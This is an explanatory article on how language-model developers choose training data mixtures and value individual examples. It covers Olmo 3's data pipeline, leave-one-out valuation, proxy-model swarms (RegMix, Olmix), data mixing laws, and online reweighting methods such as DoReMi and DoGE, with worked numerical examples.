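# Choosing Training Data Mixtures and Valuing Individual Training Examples

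## What it means to choose a mixture and to value an example

Data curation is the choice of what data a machine learning model learns from. For large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, it involves two decisions. First, developers group their text into *domains* that they treat as single units, such as code, encyclopedia articles or web pages about politics, and choose what proportion of the training text comes from each. These proportions are the *data mixture*. Second, they decide which examples within a domain to keep, drop, repeat or pay for. *Data valuation* tries to base this second decision on a number for each example. *Data attribution* is closely related, but its number measures how much an example contributed to one particular behaviour of the model.

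Developers want a better model for the same computing budget, and they want to keep harmful material out of it. Owners of text want payment, and researchers who find a model misbehaving want to know which examples are responsible. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, that choosing a mixture and valuing examples usually go together.

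### One training set

Olmo 3 is a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, which published the training data along with the models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pool of 9.31 trillion tokens and the training set of 5.93 trillion built from it. A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes text, typically a short word or a piece of a longer one. The table gives the shares by source; the first and last columns of figures are calculated from the published token counts.

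| Domain | Share of the pool | Share of the mixture | Tokens drawn per token in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 87.4% | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 10.4% | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Code | 1.5% | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.4% | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| Papers with LaTeX source | 0.2% | 0.9% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.7 |

The domains' shares of the pool make up the *natural distribution*, the mixture that results from sampling every domain in proportion to its size. The team departed from it considerably, giving code almost five times its natural share. The pool has too little code to supply that share without repetition, so training went through the code about three times on average. The average number of passes through a domain is its *repetition count*.

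The team decided which documents to keep or drop within these rows. For the web pages, they started with 252.6 billion documents. Filtering out spam, odd lengths, garbled text and languages other than English left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. One classifier then sorted the remaining documents into 24 topics, and another scored their quality. The team split each topic into 20 tiers by score, making 480 bins, and gave each topic its own rule for how often to use each tier. In the example that Ettinger and colleagues plot, the rule drops the bottom 40% of documents and includes the top 5% seven times.

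The quality classifier in this procedure had learned to tell chatbot conversations and question-and-answer text from ordinary web pages, so a high score means that a page resembles the first kind of writing. Scoring a page this way takes little enough compute to run on ten billion documents, which is a major advantage. But resemblance to good text could easily be a poor guide to how useful a document is to a model, and the procedure didn't measure what any single document did for the model. Valuation methods try to measure that effect directly.

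### Stages, loss and bits per byte

Language models are trained in several stages. *Pretraining* comes first and is long, using general text; for Olmo 3 it used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. *Midtraining* is shorter and uses selected data, which for Olmo 3 was 100 billion tokens heavy in mathematics, code and question answering. Olmo 3 then trained on a further 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on model size, that included many long documents. *Post-training* turns the model into an assistant, using example conversations, pairs of better and worse responses, and reinforcement learning. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that midtraining has no standard definition and uses the term for any phase between the other two, typically with less data than pretraining and more than post-training.

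During pretraining the model predicts each next token from the ones before it. The *loss* measures how badly it does. If the model gave probability p to the token that in fact came next, its loss on that token is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p shrinks. For a text x of |x| tokens, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models*, take the average:

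ℓ(x; θ) = −(1/|x|) · Σ log p(next token | tokens so far; θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The *gradient* of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, giving how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. In stochastic gradient descent, each training step computes the gradient on a small random batch of text and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Each example changes the model through these steps, and many methods rely on this to estimate an example's value from gradients.

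A model can lower its training loss by memorising, so developers judge it on *validation data*, text they hold out of training. Liu and colleagues distinguish between validation text from the same domains as the training data and validation text from other domains. This matters because the best mixture for predicting web pages like those in the training data may not be the best for answering medical exam questions.

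Experiments on data mostly use small models, which answer many exam questions at chance level whatever their training data, so their scores on those questions carry no information about the mixture. Ettinger and colleagues instead use *bits per byte* (BPB), which is the model's negative log-likelihood for the correct answer, in bits, divided by the answer's length in bytes. If the answer is "Paris", which is five bytes long, a model that gives it probability 1/32 needs 5 bits and scores 1.0, while a model that gives it probability 1/4 needs 2 bits and scores 0.4. Lower is better, and BPB reflects the improvement even if both models would have picked a different city.

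### Two decisions, one question

Write a mixture over k domains as a vector w = (w₁, …, wₖ), with no entry below zero and all entries summing to 1. At each draw, training takes its text from domain i with probability wᵢ. Let θ(w) be the parameters that come out at the end, and L the loss on validation data. The best mixture, in the formulation of Chen and colleagues, is then

w* = the w that minimises L(θ(w))

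The formula is short because θ(w) stands for an entire training run.

Valuation needs the same thing at a finer grain. Let N be the set of all n training examples. A *utility function* U assigns a score to every subset S of N. The usual choice, which Wang and Jia (2022) set out in *Data Banzhaf*, is the held-out accuracy of a model trained on S and nothing else. The *marginal contribution* of example i to a subset S that lacks it is

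U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S)

An example's value can be negative, as when a mislabeled photograph makes an image classifier worse. The set-up comes from cooperative game theory. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) treats examples as players, a subset of them as a coalition, and test performance as the coalition's payoff.

L(θ(w)) and U(S) each take a description of a training set and return a score for the resulting model. We choose between two mixtures by comparing L at two values of w, and we value an example by comparing U at two subsets. Both comparisons are counterfactual, since they concern how the model would differ if its developers had trained it on other data.

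"Other data" covers several different changes, and Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, define three of them for a measured behaviour f. Removing example z changes f by f(θ without z) − f(θ). Reweighting z means training with weight 1 + ε on it, and the effect is measured by the derivative of f with respect to ε at ε = 0. Replacing mixture w with w′ changes f by f(θ(w′)) − f(θ(w)). They argue that an estimate of one effect does not justify acting on another. For example, giving slightly more weight to a page of insults in a web corpus might well raise the toxicity of the model's output, but deleting the page may still change nothing, because a thousand similar pages remain. The developers could not infer from either result what would happen if they halved the share of forum text.

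### The leave-one-out value

The obvious first idea is to remove one example, train again, and look at the difference:

φ(i) = U(N) − U(N without i)

This is the *leave-one-out value*. If accuracy is 90% with the example and 89.9% without it, the example is worth 0.1 percentage points. Rozemberczki and colleagues trace the method to work by Cook in 1977, and *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (2026) calls it the most direct and conceptually faithful approach. That description fits because the definition contains no approximation, requires no choice of weights, and concerns the training set that the developers actually used.

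The leave-one-out value can be misleading when examples are redundant. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) illustrates this with a toy classification problem in which the data points lie in clusters. Removing one point from a cluster of two or more doesn't change the classifier's decision boundary, so every such point gets a value of exactly zero, and only the one point without neighbours gets a nonzero value. Yet deleting all the zero-valued points would remove whole regions of the data. On web text, where the same fact appears on thousands of pages, almost all values would probably be zero or close to it. The leave-one-out value is an example's marginal contribution to a single subset, the full remaining data. *OpenDataVal* (2023), a benchmark of valuation methods, describes the natural generalisation, which is to average an example's marginal contributions over subsets of a given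 size. The Shapley value, which has its own section below, averages over all sizes.

### Why exact answers are out of reach

Each evaluation of L or U requires a training run. Ettinger and colleagues report that training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, 47 of them before post-training, and cost about $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Leave-one-out requires one retraining per example, as *LossVal* (2024) notes. At 47 days each, retraining for a billion documents would take almost 130 million years on the same cluster.

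Leave-one-out removes only one example at a time, so it tests few of the possible subsets. A set of n examples has 2ⁿ subsets, which is about a million for 20 examples and more than 10⁹⁰ for 300. There are also too many mixtures to test them all. Even if the shares of the 24 web topics are limited to multiples of 5%, there are about 960 billion mixtures. The standard workaround for choosing proportions is to train many small *proxy models* on different mixtures and fit a formula that predicts the results for the rest.

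Training is also random. The starting parameters and the order of the batches vary from run to run, so U(S) varies slightly even for a fixed S, and the effect of a single example is usually smaller than this variation. Wang and Jia measured the problem on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They computed leave-one-out values for 20 images, 5 of them with wrong labels, in five runs that differed only in the random seed. The average rank correlation between runs was about 0.001, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, so using the values to find the wrong labels would have been no better than picking images at random. In principle, the remedy is to define U as the average over many runs, and *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds such an average into its definition of influence. Averaging makes the quantity well defined, but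 it multiplies the amount of computation, which was already prohibitive.

Even with unlimited computing power, the best mixture would still depend on which behaviours one chooses to measure. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open corpus from before Olmo 3, reports that 1-billion-parameter models trained on different mixtures predicted web text about equally well, but leaving out code made them worse at predicting code. Ettinger and colleagues later found the same dependence across 54 tasks, again in 1-billion-parameter models. Compared with the natural distribution of web topics, their optimised mixture improved BPB by 0.056 on average and by 0.209 at best, but it did worse on 13 of the tasks, by up to 0.035. When they changed the tasks to emphasise question answering, mathematics or coding, the same procedure returned different mixtures.

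Li and colleagues show the dependence more sharply for single examples. They used a simple classifier for pictures of clothing because its training problem has exactly one solution, which let them compute counterfactual effects to high accuracy. Ranking the examples by their effect on the loss for a test image gave significantly different results from ranking them by their effect on the classifier's raw output for that image. The ranking also changed significantly when they measured the effect of giving an example extra weight instead of removing it. Approximation error can't explain these differences, so two valuation methods that disagree may both be correct answers to different questions. Rankings for language models seem likely to depend on these choices at least as much, since their behaviours are harder to define.

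### What the answers are for

How much these problems matter depends on how the values are used. As Wang and Jia observe, cleaning a dataset requires only a ranking, since the lowest-ranked examples are the ones removed. Multiplying every value by the same positive factor doesn't change which examples those are.

Removing harmful behaviour is harder, because the behaviour may not come from just a few documents. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues (2025) traced toxic output in a 160-million-parameter model back to its training documents. Dropping the top-ranked 10% of documents cut toxicity by no more than 10%. Dropping half cut it by 33% but raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error computed from the loss, by 21%.

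How much a text helps in getting more out of a computing budget can depend on when the model trains on it. Matlin and colleagues point out that text that helped form an ability may add little once the model has it, while other text becomes useful only after the model has learned some prerequisite. A correct account of which text mattered in the last run could therefore be a poor guide to what to buy or repeat in the next.

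When data values determine payments, sellers respond to the payment rule. *Do Data Valuations Make Good Data Prices?* (2025) considers a market in which sellers report what their data costs them, and these reports help determine which data the buyers use. If the market pays each seller the leave-one-out value of their data, a seller gains by misreporting that cost. The paper proves this even for values computed exactly, without noise or approximation.

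## Predicting a good mixture from many small training runs

Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe how the Allen Institute for AI used proxy models to choose the mixture for Olmo 3, and they note that many published methods follow the same three steps:

1. Train a *swarm*: draw some mixtures at random, train a proxy on each, and measure every proxy on the chosen tasks.
2. Fit a regression, a function that takes a mixture and returns a predicted score.
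3. Search for the mixture with the best predicted score, and train the *target model*, the full-size one, on it.

The random mixtures usually come from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates lists of proportions that sum to 1. Its parameters control the average mixture and how much individual draws vary around it. The methods differ in most other ways, including the size of the proxies, the number of runs, the form of the regression, and what they assume about how proxy results carry over to the target model.

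### RegMix

In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used 17 domains from the Pile, a public text collection. They trained 512 proxy models of 1 million parameters on 1 billion tokens each, and used the results to predict loss on the Pile's web pages. They chose that loss because it tracked performance on exam questions better than loss on Wikipedia did among 64 models with 1 billion parameters.

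Liu and colleagues compared a linear formula with boosted decision trees for the regression. A decision tree sorts mixtures by yes-or-no tests, such as whether the web share exceeds 30%, and predicts the same score for all mixtures with the same answers. Boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Boosted trees can fit a relationship of almost any shape, but they need a lot of data because they assume no shape in advance. Once the trees are built, predicting scores for a million candidate mixtures takes less than ten seconds of processor time. The researchers averaged the 100 mixtures with the best predicted scores to guard against a bad prediction for any single one.

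The method relies on *rank invariance*, the assumption that if one mixture beats another for small models trained briefly, it also does so for large models trained longer. In a test on new mixtures, the boosted trees' predicted ranking had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the actual ranking of 1-billion-parameter models trained on 25 billion tokens. The linear formula's correlation was 0.88. Training more small models improved predictions more than training each one longer, since 512 runs of 0.2 billion tokens gave better predictions than 128 runs of 0.8 billion.

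Chen and colleagues noticed that RegMix used the same mixtures to decide when to stop adding trees and to report accuracy, so the correlation of 0.97 may be somewhat inflated. The practical gain was also modest. The model trained on RegMix's mixture averaged 47.3% over 14 exam tasks, against 45.1% for the proportions the Pile's creators picked by hand. Training on the web pages alone gave 46.8%, so most of the improvement could be had without a swarm of small runs.

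CLIMB, which Diao and colleagues published in 2025, keeps the boosted trees but builds the swarm in rounds, so that each round's results can guide the choice of mixtures for the next. It forms its domains by clustering the text. Its proxies have 350 million parameters, many more than RegMix's. Chen and colleagues list 112 runs for 21 domains.

### Data mixing laws

The alternative is to assume a formula and fit its coefficients. To find a formula, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, started with two domains, GitHub code and web pages. They trained models of 70 and 160 million parameters on five mixtures and measured the loss on each domain. After they subtracted a constant from the loss, the logarithm of the remainder was linear in the domain's share of the mixture, so the loss follows an exponential curve. Research on model scaling more often uses power laws, but a power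 law goes to infinity as the share approaches zero, while a model trained without any code still has a finite loss on code.

They then added books as a third domain, trained on 32 mixtures, fitted four candidate formulas to 24 of them and tested the formulas on the other eight. Two of the four predicted about equally well, and they kept the one with fewer coefficients. For m domains with shares w₁ to wₘ, the loss on domain i is

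Lᵢ(w) = cᵢ + aᵢ · exp(tᵢ₁w₁ + tᵢ₂w₂ + … + tᵢₘwₘ)

Here cᵢ is the part of the loss that no change of mixture can remove. The coefficient tᵢⱼ measures how training on domain j affects the loss on domain i, and a negative value means that domain j helps. On the eight test mixtures, the formula's average error for code was 0.037, compared with 0.876 for always guessing the midpoint of the observed range.

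When Ye and colleagues fitted the formula to five broad divisions of the Pile, most of the coefficients between different domains were near zero. Training on one kind of text mainly helped the model predict text of that kind. But training on dialogue also improved predictions of internet text, and training on code and mathematics made predictions of prose worse.

Liu and colleagues doubt that such laws capture how domains interact. When they plotted loss on each domain against that domain's own share, mathematics problems gave a clean curve, but web pages and most other domains didn't. This is a good argument against formulas that use only one domain's share, but a weaker one against the formula above, which uses all the shares, because points will scatter around a one-variable curve whenever other domains affect the loss.

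### A two-domain example

Suppose that a training set contains only code and general web text, with p the share of code. Suppose also that the developers care about two tasks, one on writing code and one on answering questions, and that the fitted laws for bits per byte are

code task: 0.6 + exp(−1.5p)

question task: 0.7 + exp(−0.8(1 − p))

| Code share p | Code task | Question task | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
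| 0 | 1.600 | 1.149 | 1.375 |
| 0.25 | 1.287 | 1.249 | 1.268 |
| 0.50 | 1.072 | 1.370 | 1.221 |
| 0.62 | 0.995 | 1.438 | 1.216 |
| 0.75 | 0.925 | 1.519 | 1.222 |
| 1 | 0.823 | 1.700 | 1.262 |

Each task on its own is best at an extreme, all code or no code. The average is lowest where the gain on one task from a little more code exactly cancels the loss on the other:

1.5 · exp(−1.5p) = 0.8 · exp(−0.8(1 − p))

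Taking logarithms gives p = (ln(1.5/0.8) + 0.8)/2.3, or about 0.62.

The average changes little near its lowest point. Any share between 50% and 75% comes within 0.006 of the best score, so a moderate error in the fit could move the recommended share a long way while barely worsening the average. The choice of tasks matters much more. If the developers count the question task twice, the same calculation gives a best share of about 32%.

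### Getting from the proxy to the target

Ye and colleagues reject rank invariance, citing several studies in which the ranking of mixtures changed with model size and training length, so that the best mixture for a proxy could be mediocre for the target. They instead extrapolate each mixture's loss to the target scale before fitting the mixing law. For every mixture, they train models of four sizes, from 70 to 410 million parameters, on 30 billion tokens. They use a power law in training steps to predict each model's loss after a full-length run, and another in model size to extend the prediction to the target. They then fit the mixing law to these predicted losses.

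They used 20 mixtures to choose proportions for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens of RedPajama, another public corpus. The model took 73% of the training steps to match the final performance of one trained on RedPajama's default mixture. Reaching the new model's final loss with the default mixture would have taken an estimated 48% more steps.

However, choosing the mixture by extrapolation took more than five times as much compute as training the target model. Training takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations, which comes to about 3.4 × 10²¹ for the 80 small runs and 6 × 10²⁰ for the target run. The method can be worthwhile only when the target run is far larger than this one.

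Later work has tried to build scale into the mixing law. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) points out that a law relating only mixture and loss can't extrapolate to larger models. It reports better benchmark accuracy than baseline methods, with less compute, on models of up to 55 billion parameters (about 1.2 billion active per token). But adding scale to a law doesn't guarantee that the recommended mixture will depend on scale. In an *additive* law, terms for model size and data size are added to the term for the mixture, so they change every mixture's predicted loss by the same amount. Chen, Miao and colleagues observe in their survey that this amounts to assuming rank invariance again.

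### The study behind Olmo 3

Chen and colleagues found that earlier papers rarely justified their settings, and that the settings they did justify contradicted one another, so they varied the settings one at a time. Their target models had 1 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens. The domains were the 24 web topics, and the score was average BPB over 52 tasks in mathematics, code and question answering. The table compares their final recommendation with the three methods above; runs per domain are calculated from the other columns.

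| Method | Parameters per proxy | Mixtures tried | Domains | Runs per domain | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegMix | 1 million (as labelled) | 512 | 17 | 30 | Boosted trees |
| Data mixing laws | 70 to 410 million | 20 at each of 4 sizes | 7 | 11 | Exponential law |
| CLIMB | 350 million | 112 | 21 | 5 | Boosted trees |
| Olmix | 30 million | 75 | 24 | 3 | Exponential law, one per task |

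#### Proxy size

Olmix tested how small a proxy can be by training proxies and targets on the same mixtures and comparing the two rankings. The correlation was only about 0.73 for proxies with 1 million parameters, but above 0.89 for those with 15 million or more, and 0.896 for the 30-million size that Olmix adopted. These figures aren't comparable with RegMix's 0.97 because RegMix measured how well a regression predicted the ranking on one kind of text, while Olmix compared the measured scores of proxies and targets, averaged over 52 tasks.

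The poor result at 1 million parameters concerns a far weaker model than RegMix's "1M" proxy, so it conflicts less with RegMix than it seems to. Chen and colleagues found from RegMix's public code that its proxy was closer to 15 million parameters. The difference appears to come from how the two teams count embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model stores for each token in its vocabulary. Liu and colleagues leave embeddings out of their model sizes, while the Olmix sizes evidently include them: Olmix's 15-million proxy has a vocabulary of 100,352 tokens with 128 numbers each, which already makes 12.8 million. By the same arithmetic, embeddings take up nearly all of Olmix's 1-million proxy, leaving at most some tens of thousands of parameters for everything else.

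How parameters are counted also affects RegMix's reported compute. Liu and colleagues estimate that their 512 proxy runs used about 2% of the compute of one target run. With 15 million parameters per proxy, the 6 × parameters × tokens rule gives about 30%.

#### Number of runs and shape of the regression

The exponential law has m + 1 coefficients for each task after the redundant one is removed, so a unique fit needs at least m + 1 runs. Chen and colleagues tried one to five times that number with 6, 12, 18 and 24 domains. The curves of error against this multiple overlapped, and the error was close to zero from three times upward. They therefore advise using at least 3(m + 1) runs, or 75 for 24 domains. Every run yields a score on every task, so adding tasks requires more fits but no more training.

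They present this linear growth as a correction to Ye and colleagues, who they say assumed quadratic growth, but that isn't quite fair. The number of coefficients in Ye and colleagues' formula can grow quadratically, but Ye and colleagues report that the number of runs it needs doesn't grow at the same rate, which they attribute to most of the coefficients being near zero.

The number of runs also explains why earlier papers each recommended a different regression. With 25 runs, BiMix, a power law in the shares, fit best. From 75 runs on, the exponential law consistently fit best, while boosted trees needed more than the 118 runs available to fit well. A team with 512 runs, like RegMix's, could reasonably prefer trees. With 128 runs, the exponential law also led to the best 1-billion-parameter models.

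Where the random mixtures were centred mattered less. Centring them on the natural distribution gave targets an average BPB of 0.765, compared with 0.763 for an already optimised mixture and 0.797 for a deliberately bad one. For web topics, letting some runs leave out domains helped, presumably because some topics are worth dropping. For whole sources such as code or academic papers, which developers had already selected for quality, including every source in every run worked better.

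#### One fit per task

Fitting a separate law to each task and averaging the predictions gave an average BPB of 0.765, against 0.774 for a single law fitted to the average score. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater flexibility of many separate laws. In the two-domain example, one exponential of a weighted sum can only rise or only fall as p increases, so it can't reproduce an average that falls and then rises. With any number of domains, a single such law is always lowest when all the weight goes to one domain, so minimizing it gives a balanced mixture only under an added constraint, such as a cap on repetition. A sum of several exponentials can be lowest at a mixture of domains.

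#### A penalty for leaving the natural distribution

Because the fitted function is convex, a standard solver can find its exact minimum. The exact minimum had the best predicted score but didn't produce the best target model. Chen and colleagues got better targets by minimising

predicted average BPB + λ · Σ wⱼ ln(wⱼ/w⁰ⱼ)

where w⁰ is the natural distribution. The sum, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the mixture equals the natural distribution and grows as the two move apart. The best setting they tried was λ = 0.05. They explain the benefit by errors in the fit and in the transfer from proxy to target. A solver that looks for the lowest prediction tends to find places where the prediction is too low, and those are more likely far away from the mixtures that the swarm covered.

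In the two-domain example, suppose code makes up 10% of the available text. With λ = 0.05, the recommended share of code drops from 0.62 to about 0.48, and the predicted average gets worse by less than 0.01. This difference is small if the law's predictions are off by as much. The solver also limits how often each domain may repeat, which the section on scarce data covers.

#### What the swarm costs

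Training one 30-million-parameter proxy on 3 billion tokens takes 6 × (3 × 10⁷) × (3 × 10⁹), or 5.4 × 10¹⁷, operations. Training 75 of them takes about 4 × 10¹⁹, roughly 7% of the target run's 6 × 10²⁰. The main experiments used 128 proxies, which raises the share to between 11% and 12%.

The same swarm uses less than 0.02% of the compute needed to train a production model with 7 billion parameters on 5.9 trillion tokens. But correlations between proxy and target have been measured only up to 1 billion parameters, and Chen and colleagues say larger models should be checked next. The evidence that the ranking carries over is therefore weakest for these larger models, where the method saves the most compute.

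Methods that make stronger assumptions can train even fewer models. Chen, Miao and colleagues describe two, MixMin and MDE, that train a separate model on each domain and approximate a model trained on the mixture with a weighted combination of the domain models' predictions. The approximation holds only under idealised conditions.

### Reusing a mixture when the domains change

These methods assume a fixed list of domains, but in practice developers keep adding, removing, splitting and cleaning datasets until the final run begins. Ai2's announcement of *Olmix* describes a corpus going through dozens of iterations. Training a new swarm after each one would soon use more compute than the methods save.

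*Mixture reuse* avoids most of the repeated work. It keeps the ratios among the unchanged domains and treats those domains as one. Suppose that three domains have shares of 25%, 25% and 50%, and that the developers add a fourth. They need to find only the share of the old group and the share of the new domain. If the swarm yields 40% and 60%, the full mixture is 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%. Since the number of runs grows with the number of domains, two domains require far fewer runs than four. When developers remove a domain, they only need to rescale the remaining shares, without any new runs.

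Chen and colleagues tested this on five successive updates that expanded the set from 24 web topics to 64 domains, including programming languages and academic papers.

| Strategy | Proxy runs | Improvement over the natural distribution |
|---|---|---|
| New swarm after every update | 832 | 12.2% |
| Reuse of all unchanged ratios | 216 | 11.6% |
| Reuse of most unchanged ratios | 272 | 12.0% |

Reusing all unchanged ratios kept 95% of the gain with 74% fewer runs. The improvement from new swarms fell to 10.8% when their budget was cut to roughly that of the reuse strategies, so reuse worked better at that budget. The best reuse mixture reached the natural distribution's final score in about 20,000 training steps instead of 61,000.

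Reusing the old ratios works worst when old and new domains affect the same tasks. After the team added a collection of code, the best share for the web topic on software development changed considerably, because both sources help with programming. Assuming that the exponential law holds exactly, Chen and colleagues prove that the loss from reuse is at most the product of a constant, the distance between the old ratios and the ideal new ones, and a measure of how strongly the two groups of domains affect the same tasks. The remedy, shown in the third row of the table, is to recompute the software topic's share along with those of the new domains. The team chose that topic by judgement, since they have no general procedure for deciding which ratios to recompute.

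### Why the loss depends on the mixture in this way

Ye and colleagues found their formula by trying several and keeping a simple one that fit the data. Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, try to derive the relation from assumptions about what a model learns. They start from an existing theory in which knowledge consists of separate skills whose frequencies follow a power law, so a few are very common and most are rare. A model of limited capacity learns the most common skills first and fails on the rest. Loss then falls as a power of model size, as scaling experiments have found.

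The extension to several domains assumes that all domains share the common skills, such as basic grammar, but that each has its own rare ones. The rare skills compete for the capacity left over from the shared ones. If the model learns the skills of domain i down to rank xᵢ, its loss on that domain is cᵢxᵢ^(−bᵢ) plus a constant, where bᵢ describes how quickly the domain's skills become rare. Training divides the capacity to minimise the average of these losses, weighted by the domains' shares in the mixture. If two domains have equal c and b = 1, and the shared skills are ignored, capacity divides in proportion to the square roots of the shares, so an 80/20 mixture gives the larger domain twice as much capacity as the smaller one. This accounts for the interaction between domains, since a larger share for code leaves less capacity for the other domains.

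By itself, this version makes a false prediction. If developers want the lowest average loss over some blend of domains, it always tells them to train on that same blend, whereas in experiments the best training mixture often differs considerably from the one used for testing. Dai and Zheng therefore add a second term:

Lᵢ ≈ cᵢxᵢ^(−bᵢ) + Aᵢ(D·wᵢ)^(−aᵢ) + Eᵢ

D is the total number of training tokens, so D·wᵢ is the number of tokens from domain i. The new term reflects that a model learns a skill imprecisely from few examples, and it shifts the best mixture toward domains that are harder to learn.

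They fitted the formula to results from the 64 RegMix models with 1 billion parameters. On held-out mixtures, its average relative error was 1.5%, against 2.2% for the additive law, 6.5% for RegMix's boosted trees and 7.0% for the exponential law. The formula has 85 coefficients for the 17 domains, compared with 323 for the exponential law. Its advantage is smaller than the relative errors suggest, because its absolute error was 0.034 against 0.059 for the exponential law, and 64 mixtures are far too few for boosted trees, judging by the Olmix results.

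The formula is also relevant to the dispute over rank invariance, because the best mixture it gives depends on model size and data size. Dai and Zheng fitted it to models with 200 million parameters and used it to calculate the best mixture for 700 million. A 700-million-parameter model trained on that mixture reached a lower loss than one trained on the best mixture for 200 million. Rankings of mixtures may well be stable enough to rule out bad ones, as RegMix and Olmix found, while the exact optimum changes with scale.

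The theory doesn't fully explain the exponential law, because it leads to a different formula and so doesn't show why an exponential fits as well as it does. The two formulas disagree most when a domain's share is zero, where the new term becomes infinite. Ye and colleagues rejected power laws for this reason, and Dai and Zheng had to leave out mixtures with zero shares when they fitted formulas of this kind. The Olmix team relied on such mixtures to learn which web topics to drop.

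The derivation is for linear regression trained in a single pass over the data. The formula's good fit to language models supports extending the derivation to them but doesn't prove that it holds. The derivation also assumes that rare skills don't overlap, which is false for a code collection and a web topic about software. Dai and Zheng found that predictions stayed accurate with up to 40% overlap, but they tested this on synthetic data. Fitting the formula is also a non-convex problem, so the result can depend on the starting values.

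The theory's most serious gap for a developer is that it predicts loss only on domains in the training set. The Olmo 3 team chose its mixture by task performance, and Dai and Zheng leave extending the theory to tasks for future work.

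## Adjusting proportions during training

Researchers use a swarm to compare the effects of different mixtures on finished models. Other methods adjust the domains' weights during training, using signals such as the loss or gradient on each domain, so one or two runs can be enough. *Offline* methods do this while training a proxy, then train the target model on a fixed mixture, whereas *online* methods change the mixture as the target model trains. In their survey, Liu and colleagues describe most online methods as variants of offline ones in which the target model replaces the proxy.

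### DoReMi

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, start from the problem that a high loss on a domain is ambiguous. The model may have more to learn there, or the text may simply be hard to predict, like a list of serial numbers. To tell these apart, they subtract the loss of a reference model on the same text. The difference is the *excess loss*, and a large value means that the text is learnable but the proxy hasn't learned it yet. The method has three steps:

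1. Train a small reference model on a starting mixture, such as the natural distribution.
2. Train a proxy of the same size from scratch. At each training step, sample all domains equally, measure each domain's excess loss, and raise the weights of domains where it is large. Multiply each domain's loss by its weight before updating the proxy's parameters.
3. Average the weights over all steps and train the target model on data sampled in those proportions.

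For k domains with weights wᵢ, the update in step 2 is

λᵢ = average over domain i's tokens of max(proxy loss − reference loss, 0)

vᵢ = wᵢ · exp(η·λᵢ)

new wᵢ = (1 − c) · vᵢ/(v₁ + … + vₖ) + c/k

The step size η is 1 and the smoothing constant c is 0.001. Smoothing keeps every weight above zero, which matters because multiplication can never raise a weight that has reached zero. Here is one update with three domains and invented excess losses:

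| Domain | Old weight w | Excess loss λ | w · exp(λ) | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.500 | 0.10 | 0.553 | 0.442 |
| Code | 0.300 | 0.20 | 0.366 | 0.293 |
| Books | 0.200 | 0.50 | 0.330 | 0.264 |

Code loses a little weight even though the proxy model has a higher loss on it than the reference model does, because the gap is much larger on books. Only the differences between the domains' excess losses affect the update, so adding 0.3 to all three would give the same new weights.

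These updates compound quickly. Without the smoothing, if one domain's excess loss stayed 0.1 above another's for 100 steps, the ratio of their weights would grow by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The weights at any single step can be extreme, so the averaging in step 3 is important.

The update is part of a *minimax* problem, in which the proxy's parameters minimise the weighted excess loss while the domain weights maximise it. The method thus aims to improve the domain with the worst excess loss, and it doesn't use exam questions or any other downstream task.

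Xie and colleagues used proxy models with 280 million parameters to choose proportions for an 8-billion-parameter model, which they trained for 200,000 steps on the 22 domains of the Pile. Its average accuracy on five tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher than that of a baseline trained with the Pile's hand-picked proportions, and it matched the baseline's final accuracy after 75,000 steps. The share of the Pile's main web collection rose from 11% to 61%, while that of scientific papers from arXiv fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. The model still had lower loss than the baseline on all 22 domains. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable text both need few examples, and that training on the domains in between improves predictions on the others.

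These experiments already showed signs of instability. A proxy with 1 billion parameters put the most extra weight on a different web collection, and its mixture helped the 8-billion-parameter model less. That proxy also predicted every domain worse than an ordinary model of the same size. Xie and colleagues suspect this is because the proxy's training multiplies losses by the weights, while the target model's training samples data in proportion to them. On a second dataset with eight domains, one round of DoReMi did no better than equal shares. A second round, which used a reference model trained on the first round's mixture, did as well as proportions that other researchers had tuned on downstream tasks.

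### DoGE

Fan, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2023), in *DoGE*, object that developers want a low average loss on validation data, not a smaller gap to a reference model. Their method drops the reference model and identifies which domain's gradient would lower the loss on all domains together.

Let gⱼ be the gradient of the loss on domain j. One training step with weights w changes the parameters by −η(w₁g₁ + … + wₖgₖ). For a small step, the sum of the losses on all domains then changes by about −η(w₁W₁ + … + wₖWₖ), where

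Wⱼ = gⱼ · (g₁ + … + gₖ)

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds the results. It is positive when two gradients point in broadly the same direction. The loss falls fastest if the weight goes to domains with large Wⱼ, but a penalty on sudden changes keeps the weights from jumping to a single domain. The resulting update again multiplies each wⱼ by exp(ηWⱼ/μ) and rescales the weights to sum to 1. A larger μ makes the weights change more slowly.

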